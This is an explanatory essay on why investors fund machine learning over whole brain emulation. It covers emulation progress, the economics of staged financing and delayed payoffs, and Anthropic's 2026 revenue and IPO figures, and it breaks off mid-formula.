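# Why investors fund machine learning and not brain emulation

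## Brain emulation, machine learning and the argument about money

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail, then using the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons.

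Machine learning is the technology behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence. Its practitioners write a program with many adjustable numbers rather than copying a brain. They feed the program data, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the program does better at its task.

Machine learning and brain emulation could each, in principle, produce software that does most of the intellectual work people do. If machine learning produced it, the software would be artificial general intelligence (AGI). A working emulation of a human brain would be able to do this work because the original brain could. Investors have put vastly more money into machine learning than into emulation. One explanation is that a machine-learning company can sell what it has at each stage of development, while an emulation company has little to sell until the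 emulation is finished or nearly so. If this is right, the timing of the returns also affects which technology arrives first.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where it means software that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. In their usage, a simulation only has to reproduce the results. In their formal version, a brain has state x(t) at time t and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). An input I changes the state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs within some tolerance when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

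Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating a brain. A brain is probably chaotic, so two copies that start almost alike will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between machine learning and brain emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. This difference matters for funding because most software buyers pay for outputs and have no reason to pay extra for internal workings that match somebody's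 brain.

Brain emulation is attractive mainly because it seems to need no theory of intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994), who called emulations "uploads", compared it to moving a program to a new computer. A programmer who knows the language can do this without understanding the program. In the same way, a team that understood single brain cells and their connections could copy a mind without knowing how the whole produces thought. But people who do not know what the parts of a brain model do will find it hard to take out a useful part and sell it.

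### The three tasks

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and modelling the two together.

Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Researchers can insert electrodes into the brain to detect each spike (the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand cells. They can also engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film the glow through a microscope. This method covers up to about a million neurons in a mouse, but is too slow to pick out single spikes in many kinds of neuron.

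A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, and making one requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people then correct its mistakes. Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the correction time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The essay describes a tracing program from Google Research that cuts this labour about eightyfold. Electron microscope images also reveal very little chemistry. They do not show which receptors sit at a synapse (the junction between two neurons), and the receptors help determine how strongly one neuron drives the next.

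Modelling combines the connectome with recordings of neural activity. Modellers represent each neuron as an equation, and even a simple neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters. The connectome determines which equations feed into which, and the recordings show what values the parameters should take. Modellers then compare the model's activity with recordings not used for fitting, or connect the model to a simulated body and check whether it behaves like the animal.

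Machine learning doesn't have to reproduce an original, so there is no point at which the product is complete. A translation program that garbles one sentence in ten is still useful to a tourist, and a better version next year is more useful. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, said in a 2019 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *EP3 Dr. Ben Goertzel*) that the founders of AI wanted something like human intelligence, and that their successors discovered programs could do single tasks very well by methods quite unlike a person's. Goertzel regards this narrowness as a scientific limitation, but it is convenient for companies because they can turn each ability into a product without waiting for the others.

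### Where the argument came from

The pieces of the financial argument appeared separately, and some of the people who supplied them did not share its conclusion.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the claim about profitable machines in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He observed that the best robots of the day cost as much as houses and had only a few profitable uses, such as welding and spray-painting cars. Those uses still encouraged research, which he expected to lead to much larger growth.

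Hanson made the corresponding claim about emulation in a 1994 essay. He imagined "proto-uploads", brain models that are nearly good enough but get some important detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion. He thought that most of them would go mad or attempt suicide. A working upload, by contrast, could write novels or do mathematics for a living, so there would be "big money to be made" in creating more of them. Hanson expected the money to arrive suddenly, and therefore expected a sharp transition. He did not infer that AI would come first. His essay assumes that designing an intelligent system from scratch is extremely hard, and that emulation will therefore come first.

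Tim Tyler drew the opposite conclusion. In a brief remark in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler calls emulation "a technology which doesn't work - and so which has no applications", and says such a technology is unlikely to attract funding or research. The essay is undated, but it cites Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, so it was written no earlier than that year. Tyler also argues that engineers rarely copy nature, since aeroplanes, for example, do not flap their wings. Tyler adds that the organisations best placed to pay for machine intelligence, including search companies and hedge funds, want something enormous and superhuman, while emulation offers them a human-sized mind.

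As stated, Tyler's remark about applications would apply equally to AGI in 2008, which did not work either. The difference was that unfinished AI had uses, so Tyler also needs to claim that unfinished emulation has none.

In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) treated an early emulation as an opaque box that its owner must use whole or not at all. Nobody could extract the part that handles music and run it alone. This gives limited support to the claim that emulation yields nothing to sell until it is finished. Hanson made the assumption to simplify his analysis of a world that already has emulations, and he allowed that it might not hold in later eras. Even if a finished emulation cannot be divided, building one may still require tools that could be sold along the way.

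Jim Rutt, the host of the 2019 podcast, called emulation "essentially all or nothing", whereas software was already producing incremental benefits. He said that, based on his experience in business and investment, he steers people away from projects that try to reach their final goal in a single step. Goertzel thought this unfair. He said that better brain scanners would help doctors diagnose disease, brain-like hardware could control robots, and an emulated rodent or insect would be interesting in its own right. Rutt agreed that these were good points and supposed that both approaches would gradually attract more resources.

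Even specialists were slow to see how much money AI could make without general intelligence. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, an undated interview by Koetsier, Goertzel says he used to think AI would have a broad economic impact only once it reached AGI, and had not foreseen that it could have a huge one sooner. The interview took place after large language models had become the busiest part of the field.

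### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument has four premises.

1. Machine learning pays its funders at each stage of its development.
2. Emulation pays almost nothing until it is nearly complete.
3. Investors prefer projects that pay at each stage to projects that pay only at the end.
4. More money makes a technology arrive sooner.

Therefore machine learning reaches transformative ability, here meaning the ability to do most of the intellectual work people do, before emulation does.

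Sales alone do not show that machine learning pays its funders, because a company can spend more on each generation of its product than that generation ever brings in. If investors covered such losses only because they hoped for AGI, machine learning would also be a bet on a distant prize, and the contrast with emulation would mostly disappear. Not every AI project has paid its funders along the way. Goertzel's company Webmind, which tried in the late 1990s to get intelligence to emerge from many cooperating programs, ran out of money when the dot-com boom collapsed in 2001. The premise that machine learning pays along the way is about the field as it has developed since then, and the companies' accounts could show it to be false.

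Goertzel's list of by-products is the obvious evidence against the claim that unfinished emulation earns nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expected partial results to help with pattern recognition and brain-computer interfaces, and thought that even a bare catalogue of a brain's neurons and synapses would be immensely useful for research. But to refute the claim, somebody would have to sell partial emulations, or tools made while building them, for sums that are large compared with the cost of the work. Even then, the income might not fund emulation, because a firm that makes a better microscope for emulation could do very well selling it to hospitals and spend the proceeds on something else.

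The premise about investors' preferences depends on the size of the prize, since a big enough prize can compensate for a long wait and a high chance of failure, and Hanson's "big money" would be very big. One would refute the premise by finding investors who put comparable sums, for comparable periods, into other projects that could earn nothing until complete.

The remaining assumption is that more money brings faster progress, which could be false for either technology. More spending on machine learning might eventually add little ability. Emulation might include steps that no budget can shorten, and Schons gives some reason to think so, because the work goes through dozens of stages in sequence and chemistry and physics set the pace of many of them. If money hardly speeds up emulation, machine learning may still arrive first, but emulation's lack of funding would not be the reason.

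The argument also omits how far each technology has to go. Its four premises concern only speed, and a poorly funded technology can arrive first if it has much less left to do. Hanson assumed something like this in 1994. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation at least had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. The conclusion therefore needs a fifth premise, that emulation is not so close to completion that it can arrive first on a small budget.

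Some people reach the same conclusion without mentioning money. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI thought it unrealistic to expect emulation before AGI. They reasoned that anyone who learned enough about the brain to emulate it would also discover how it learns, and that somebody would use those methods to build a brain-like AGI before the emulation was ready. If that is right, a large budget for emulation would not make it arrive before AGI, and might make AGI arrive sooner.

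### How far emulation has come

The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues for most of its entries and on Schons for the neuron counts and the mouse model.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten datasets | about half the neurons | some behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for adults of both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons | whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
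| Larval zebrafish | under a million | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain | eye control and reflex responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons | a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | very small regions, in patients | full-size simulation with estimated wiring |

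The worm is the hardest case for optimists to explain, because biologists published its first connectome in 1986 and it still has no faithful emulation. Researchers lack recordings of its neurons rather than computing power, since by Schons's estimate a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that no current algorithm can follow, so researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. They get better recordings from worms held still, but learn less about behaviour.

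Attempts to emulate the fruit fly brain have gone better. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model based on the complete wiring of the adult brain. They fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons and let them spread along the mapped connections. The resulting activity agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But the group kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere, and the model could not reproduce flight, learning or courtship.

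A simulation can have as many neurons as the human brain and still be a rough copy. Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on 14,000 graphics processors. The program ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, at a resolution that Schons puts at a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this is a simulation rather than an emulation.

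Mapping and recording are also advancing at different rates. Mapping uses preserved dead tissue, so a laboratory can spend years on a connectome and add microscopes to go faster. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Recording requires a living brain, and no one has yet captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues set that threshold for calling a recording or a model "whole brain", and they doubt that anyone will reach it in a mammal in the foreseeable future. The plan for mice and humans is therefore to infer what neurons do from their shape, chemistry and connections, after learning the rules in small animals where researchers can measure both structure and activity. For one larval zebrafish, a collaboration of Harvard,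 Google Research and the Janelia research campus has recorded 70,000 neurons and then imaged the same brain. Schons expected that connectome in 2026. It is not yet known whether the inference will work in a mammal, and Schons himself calls the approach speculative.

Schons thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. If it does, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, though the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. That human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human and not the copy of a particular person that Sandberg and Bostrom described.

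These estimates come from somebody who wants the field to succeed, and they make it unlikely that emulation is close enough to win on a small budget. They cannot show that a lack of money explains the delay. Schons attributes the shortage of data, which has delayed emulation of even small animals, to both missing techniques and missing funds, and the field would look much the same today whichever mattered more.

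## Why investors discount a payoff that comes only at the end

Jim Rutt's description of emulation as "essentially all or nothing" is a claim about what an unfinished emulation is worth. The claim can be made exact by graphing the project's payoff curve. The horizontal axis is the share of the work done, from 0 to 1, measured by cost. The vertical axis is the value of what the project's owners would have if they stopped at that point, as a share of the finished product's value.

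When a project's payoff is incremental, its value rises from the start. A software company that has written a tenth of its planned functions can release that tenth and charge for it. If the payoff is all-or-nothing, the value stays near zero until the work is almost done and then rises steeply. Most projects fall somewhere between, and the range can be described by v = wⁿ, where w is the share of the work done and v is the share of the final value. If n is 1, a half-finished project is worth half as much as a finished one. If n is 20, it is worth about a millionth as much, and even a project that is 90% finished is worth only 12% of its final value.

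The curve shows what the owners could use or sell if work stopped for good. A buyer who meant to finish the work might pay much more than that, and that price can rise while the curve is still flat.

### Four things that look like an all-or-nothing payoff

Emulation is also expensive, slow and risky, and its funders might keep little of the value they create. Any of these could deter investors, even if partial progress earned money.

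A bridge pays off only at the end but has few of the other problems that deter investors. It can't carry traffic or collect tolls until the last span is in place, so a half-built bridge is worth almost nothing. But a bridge of ordinary size costs little compared with many other public works and takes only a few years to build. Engineers know how to do it, and the owner can charge tolls.

Each of the other four properties can also occur without an all-or-nothing payoff. A city's water network may cost far more than a bridge, but the company can start billing customers as soon as it connects the first street. A timber plantation takes decades to mature, but its owner can fell and sell young trees at any time. An oil company that drills twenty wells takes a large risk on each one, but every well that strikes oil earns money even if the others are dry.

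Low appropriability means that a project's funders can keep little of the value it creates. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give the example of a clinical trial to test whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. The result would be useful at once, but no company would pay for the trial, because nobody can stop people from exercising that way for free.

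Economists have several explanations for scarce private funding that do not depend on the payoff curve. Rezaei and Yao (2024), in *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science*, quote Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private markets may underinvest in basic science because of its risk, the difficulty of appropriating its results, and increasing returns in their use. If emulation has most of these properties, the lack of investment does not show which one deters investors. A worked example can vary the properties one at a time.

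### A project in five stages

Suppose a project has five stages. Each stage costs 10 at its start, lasts two years and succeeds with probability 0.7. If a stage fails, the project ends and nobody pays for the remaining stages. Investors discount future money at 15% a year, so a sum due in two years is worth 0.756 (1/1.15²) times the same sum today.

An investor looking forward from the start has to multiply by 0.7 × 0.756 = 0.529 for each stage that comes before a payment. The expected cost in today's money is therefore

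10 × (1 + 0.529 + 0.529² + 0.529³ + 0.529⁴) = 20.4.

If the only prize comes at the end, the investor receives it in year ten, and only if all five stages succeed (a probability of 17%). Each unit of that prize is worth 0.529⁵, or 0.0415, today. To break even, the investor needs a prize of 20.4 / 0.0415, or about 490.

| Version of the project | Prize needed at the end |
|---|---|
| No risk and no discounting | 50 |
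| Discounting at 15% a year, no risk | 125 |
| Risk at every stage, no discounting | 165 |
| Discounting and risk | 490 |
| Discounting and risk, with a product worth 15 after each of the first four stages | 116 |
| Discounting and risk, with a product worth 19.7 after each of the first four stages | 0 |

In the first row, the payoff is still all-or-nothing, yet a prize of 50 is enough to cover the five stages, which cost 50 in total. An all-or-nothing payoff is worse for the investor only because the entire return is subject to the delay and risk of every stage. In an incremental project, the first product is subject to the delay and risk of only one stage. A product worth 15 after the first stage is worth as much to the investor as an extra 191 in the final prize.

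In the last row, products worth 19.7 cover the expected cost of all five stages, but an investor who expected no prize would stop after the fourth product. Income along the way can therefore bring a project close to completion without giving investors a reason to finish it.

An investor who cares only about expected returns would still fund the all-or-nothing project if the prize were worth more than 490, so the argument about emulation depends partly on how much a finished emulation would earn.

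### Staged financing and the option to abandon

The prize of 490 assumes that the investor stops paying as soon as a stage fails, which saves a lot of money. If the investor had instead promised at the outset to pay for all five stages, and the team went on spending after a failure, the expected cost would rise from 20.4 to 30.9 and the prize needed from 490 to 743.

Investors get this saving through staged financing, in which they fund a project in rounds and pay for each round only if the last one went well. The right to stop is called the option to abandon. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, show how this option can make a project worth funding even if paying for it all at once would lose money on average. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose a test has a 10% chance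 of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $890 on average, and after a bad one, the investor abandons it. The test is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than $89.

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, organise their business around this option. Kerr and colleagues examined US startups that received their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money put into them, and these produced about half of all gross returns. The investors could not tell in advance which companies these would be. At one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion, the scores partners gave companies at the outset had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns.

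Venture investors are therefore used to losing money on most investments and earning their returns from a few very large successes. The five-stage project would fit this pattern, since it has a 17% chance of paying nearly ten times the 50 spent on it. So its high chance of ending with nothing cannot by itself explain why these investors would refuse to fund emulation.

Investors are less willing to pay for expensive tests. A software company can release a website with a tenth of its planned functions and learn within weeks whether people want it. In renewable energy, a company may have to build a full-scale plant to find out whether its process works and at what cost. According to Kerr and colleagues, venture firms invested heavily in biofuel and solar technologies for a short time, discovered how expensive these tests were, and mostly withdrew from energy production. They moved to energy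 software and efficiency, where a first experiment costs less.

New tools can make a test cheaper. The nuclear startup TerraPower would once have had to spend several billion dollars building a reactor to find out whether its design worked. It can now simulate the inside of the reactor on a supercomputer first, so investors can discover a bad design for much less money, even though the final product is no easier to sell in parts.

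### Financing risk

Staged financing can also leave a sound project without money for its next round. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, call this financing risk, which they define as the risk that later investors will refuse to fund a company even though the value of its project, if fully funded, has not changed.

In their model, a young company needs a fixed sum for each attempt to clear a hurdle. The attempt may fail, lead to the sale of the company, or end inconclusively, in which case the company needs the same sum again. Investors watch a public signal that helps them predict whether others will want to invest in such companies next year. If they expect a shortage of money, they also expect a low price in any sale, because a company with no other source of cash has to accept a poor offer. The lower price can turn a worthwhile investment into a losing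 one, so investors hold back and the shortage they predicted occurs.

Strong projects avoid this trap because they are worth funding whatever other investors do, and weak projects never get money anyway. A project also avoids it if it consists of separate bets that are each profitable on their own. In the five-stage example, each of the first four stages meets this condition if its product is worth at least 18.9, which covers the stage's cost of 10 after allowing for risk and delay. An all-or-nothing project can fall into the trap because the first investor gets nothing unless a second one follows.

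Pessimism alone can stop the all-or-nothing project when nobody knows how many rounds the work will take, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume and as is certainly true of emulation. If everyone knew that the fifth stage was the last, its investor would not need anyone to invest afterwards, and would pay whenever the prize justified it. The fourth investor could then count on the fifth, and so on back to the first. Even then, the project could stop if money really did run out, as it did for many technology companies after 2000.

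Suppose that before each of the last four rounds there is a 10% chance that a healthy project finds no investor. The prize needed rises from 490 to 683 for the all-or-nothing project, and from 116 to 156 for the version with products worth 15. If the company with products can sell them for cash, it may avoid this risk altogether, since each sale brings in 15 and the next stage costs 10.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that a richer investor does not help unless that investor could pay for the project alone indefinitely. A rich investor who could not do so faces the same choice as everyone else at each round and has the same reasons to hold back. For a company that needs $5 million each period, with a discount rate of 10%, paying indefinitely means setting aside $50 million.

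Investors can also commit money in advance, often through a contract that promises a second payment if the company reaches an agreed milestone. But these contracts rarely cover more than one future round, and success is harder to define for more novel projects. If the contract cannot distinguish a failed project from a bad year in the markets, the investor has to promise the money however the project goes and loses the option to abandon it.

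If investors promise unconditionally to fund the whole five-stage project, it requires a prize of 743, which is more than it requires with a 10% chance of a funding gap at each round. The promise is better only when that chance exceeds about 12%. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal-fired power station, which uses established technology and can receive all its money at the start, with a new kind of biofuel refinery that needs pilot plants first. Investors in the refinery want to see the pilot results before they pay for the rest, so its later funding depends on market conditions at the time. Emulation is much more like the refinery.

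### The lifetime of a fund

Venture firms also have a deadline, because they invest through funds that last 10 to 12 years, as Rezaei and Yao note, and then have to return the money to their investors. The five-stage project takes ten years, so a new fund that paid for the first stage could just about wait for the prize. A fund that made the same investment in its fifth year would have to rely on selling its stake to someone else.

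Emulation does not fit this schedule even on a hopeful forecast. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, while a fund opened in 2026 would normally close by 2038. The delay would matter even if the fund had no closing date. At a discount rate of 15% a year, an investor who waits 20 years needs about sixteen times the original stake to break even, before allowing for any risk of failure.

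A more patient funder could accept a much smaller prize. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the prize needed in the five-stage project falls from 490 to 238, with the same costs and chance of success. If private investors are more impatient than is best for society, some good long projects will not get funded. This is hard to test because unfunded projects leave few records.

### Evidence from cancer trials

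Budish and colleagues tested this with cancer drugs. Before a company can sell a cancer drug in the United States, it usually has to run a trial showing that the drug is safe and helps patients live longer. The trial can be short if the patients would otherwise die soon, but it has to follow them for years if most would survive that long.

Two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011, differed in length and in who paid for them. A private company, Cougar Biotechnology, funded the trial of patients whose cancer had spread, which took three years and followed them for a median of 12.8 months. The US National Cancer Institute funded the trial of patients whose cancer had not spread, which took 18 years and followed them for a median of 9.1 years.

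To see whether this pattern was general, Budish and colleagues collected records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and matched them to survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for localised cancers, which had a rate of about 70%. Recurrent cancers, where the outlook is very poor, had more than 17,000 trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. A rough adjustment for the years of life lost to each stage hardly changed the pattern.

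Early-stage cancers might get less research because they offer scientists fewer promising ideas. To check this, the economists looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for survival. For leukaemias and lymphomas, for example, companies can use blood-cell counts and related measures, so trials need not take longer when patients live longer. Among cancers with such endpoints, longer survival was not associated with less research, which suggests that the delay itself was holding research back.

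Society also has good reason to prefer quick results, so a shortage of long trials does not prove that private firms are too impatient. To test this, Budish and colleagues compared privately funded trials with publicly funded ones. Both became scarcer as survival times rose, but the drop was significantly steeper for privately funded trials. All six technologies that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or on publicly funded trials. The economists estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost around 890,000 years of life because of long delays, worth about $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

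They suggest that managers may discount future profits more heavily than society would. Patents may also be a cause, because a US patent lasts 20 years from filing and drug companies usually file before trials begin. An 18-year trial leaves about two years of protected sales and a three-year trial leaves about 17, ignoring the extensions some drugs receive.

The model behind the study combines the two. A firm brings an invention to market only if π × M is at least the cost of doing so, where π is a year's profit under patent and

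M = p × [(ηδ)ᵀ + (ηδ)ᵀ⁺¹ + … + (ηδ)ᴸ⁻¹].

Here T is the number of years until the product goes on sale, L is the length of the patent and p is the chance of success. The factor δ discounts each year at society's rate and allows for the product becoming obsolete. The factor η is 1 for a firm as patient as society and less than 1 for an impatient one. A longer delay removes the earliest terms of the sum, which are the most valuable. The data cannot show how much of the effect comes from impatience and how much from patents.

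This is good evidence that delay deters private investment, but weak evidence about the effect of all-or-nothing payoffs. Drugs for late-stage and early-stage cancer both earn nothing until regulators approve them, so the study compares a short wait with a long one for the same kind of payoff. Cougar's three-year trial shows that a private company will fund a project with nothing to sell until the end if the wait is short.

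The estimates do not transfer directly to emulation either. An emulation company might protect its work by keeping its data and software secret, in which case an early patent would matter less. The model also treats the cost of bringing a drug to market as a single payment at the start. Budish and colleagues deliberately left out staged investment, so their results do not show how far the option to abandon a project makes up for a long wait.

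### What a milestone is worth when it earns nothing

Surrogate endpoints helped drug companies by letting them start selling sooner. Most research milestones don't bring the first sale any closer, but they still help funders decide whether to continue. This is the main reply to the claim that an all-or-nothing project gives investors nothing until it is finished.

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out how much this knowledge is worth. In their basic model, funders pay stage by stage, receive benefits only after the last stage, and may stop at any time. Each stage reveals a little more about how large the final benefit will be.

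Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project. Let μ be the benefit that the funders currently expect at the end, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain they are about it. If the funders had to decide once and for all, they should go ahead only when μ is at least C. Because they can stop later, Roberts and Weitzman show that they should continue whenever

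C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of those draws that come out at μ or higher. If there is no uncertainty, the rule reduces to the simple one. But if C and σ are both 10, the funders should continue as long as they expect a benefit of about 3. And once σ is more than about 1.25 times C, they should continue even if they expect no benefit at all.

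This is less reckless than it sounds, because the funders are only paying for the next piece of information. If it is bad they stop, and if it is good they may have found something very valuable. An oil company does the same when it pays for a seismic survey of a field it expects to be unprofitable, because the survey is cheap and might show that the field is worth developing.

The model has no discount rate, so it leaves out one of the two reasons the prize was so large in the five-stage example. The formula also assumes that uncertainty falls in proportion to the remaining cost, and Roberts and Weitzman found that the answer changes a great deal without this assumption. If uncertainty falls more slowly than the remaining cost, funders who are far from the end should continue only if the expected benefit covers nearly all of the expected cost. The right to stop is worth little to them because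 they will have spent most of the money by the time they learn anything important.

The same is true of the five-stage project. If its overall chance of success stays at 17% but all of the risk is in the first stage, the prize needed falls from 490 to 325. If all of the risk is in the last stage instead, the prize needed rises to 743, the same as if the investor could not abandon the project.

So a funder of emulation needs to know how early the project could show signs of failure. Roberts and Weitzman mention that an aircraft company can learn a lot from wind-tunnel tests on small models before spending much of its budget. Emulating a fly or a larval fish could serve the same purpose. If researchers measured the wiring and neural activity of the same fish and could not predict the activity from the wiring, funders would have good reason to doubt the plan for humans and could stop early.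 Success would be less conclusive, because the rules learned in a fish might not hold in a mammal, where they are harder to check. Some of the largest risks may therefore remain until late in the project, when most of the money has been spent.

### Selling an unfinished project

Owners can also make money from a successful milestone by selling the project to someone who will continue it. In the five-stage example with a final prize of 490, the project is worth nothing above its costs at the start. After one successful stage, a buyer could pay 19 for it and break even. This break-even price rises to 55 after two stages, 122 after three and 249 after four. An early investor can therefore make a profit in two years, even if the project will not sell a product for ten years.

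Biotechnology companies regularly sell intermediate results. Kerr and colleagues describe a company whose first experiment raises a drug's chance of becoming a major seller from 0.1% to 5%. The company can then sell the drug to a pharmaceutical company, which adds it to a large portfolio of similar bets. This works because the buyer can verify the experiment and a patent protects the seller from theft. A successful drug is also fairly safe from competition. Clean-energy startups have a much weaker market for their intermediate results, partly because any new source of energy must compete with all the existing ones.

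Some evidence suggests that investors respond to scientific progress in neuroscience too. In 2013 the US government announced the BRAIN Initiative, a large public research programme, when major drug companies had been cutting their neuroscience budgets. Rezaei and Yao found that startups with neuroscience patents then raised more venture capital than comparable startups, and at higher valuations. This was true even in first rounds, when investors worry most about whether the science will work. These companies were not trying to emulate brains, and many could expect to sell something well before a human emulation is ready. The result supports the claim that investors will pay more once somebody else has removed some of the scientific risk, but they may still insist on a product within the life of a fund.

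An emulation company that wanted to sell a milestone would need a buyer who wanted to finish the work and could afford to. The price would depend entirely on what that buyer believed about the final prize. If buyers thought the prize in the five-stage project was worth 245 instead of 490, the project's price after two successful stages would fall from 55 to 18. At that lower value, nobody would take the project after one stage, even for free, because the remaining stages would cost slightly more than they were worth. A company that had already sold a product for 15 after its first stage would still have the 15.

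## How product revenue pays for larger machine-learning systems

In the five-stage example, a product sold after one stage could pay for the next. Machine-learning companies have rarely earned enough from sales to do this. The leading developers of language models have sold products since about 2020, but for most of that time sales covered only a small part of their costs, and investors paid the rest. Sales also helped attract that investment by giving investors a reason to think that a bigger model would earn more. This loop, in which sales of one generation of a technology help pay for the next, directly or by attracting capital, is called revenue feedback.

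### From one model to the next

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it published its accounts in October 2026, before its initial public offering. The company needs little extra work to turn a finished model into a product. Businesses send requests to Claude over the internet and pay for the amount of text it processes, and individuals can buy subscriptions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) attributes much of the company's rise to an early focus on one use, writing software.

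Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, so the company soon learns what they find worth paying for. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that one group of customers was spending roughly $900 for every $100 it had spent a year earlier.

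Growth like this attracts capital. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, and in November its initial public offering, the largest on record, raised $81.3 billion. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Anthropic received about $79 billion of that and listed computing among its main uses for the money.

Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense. By September the company had promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. When it books too little, it rents more at short notice and at a much higher price. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these rentals were the main reason the company returned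 to an operating loss in the third quarter.

More computing power lets a company serve more customers and train a larger model, which may do jobs that the last one could not. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told investors that its growth had sped up after it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

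The loop breaks if the new model brings in no more money than the old one. This can happen if the new model does the same jobs only slightly better, or if competitors release equally good models and force prices down. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Money earned and money raised

Anthropic's accounts show how much of this the company funded from revenue. The table's revenue and operating losses come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), except the third-quarter figures, which come from Nolan. Operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

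| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $592 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.4 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had borrowed money that lenders could convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose as the shares became more valuable.

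A simple identity separates the effect of investors' money from the effect of sales:

next year's revenue / this year's revenue = (this year's costs / this year's revenue) × (next year's revenue / this year's costs).

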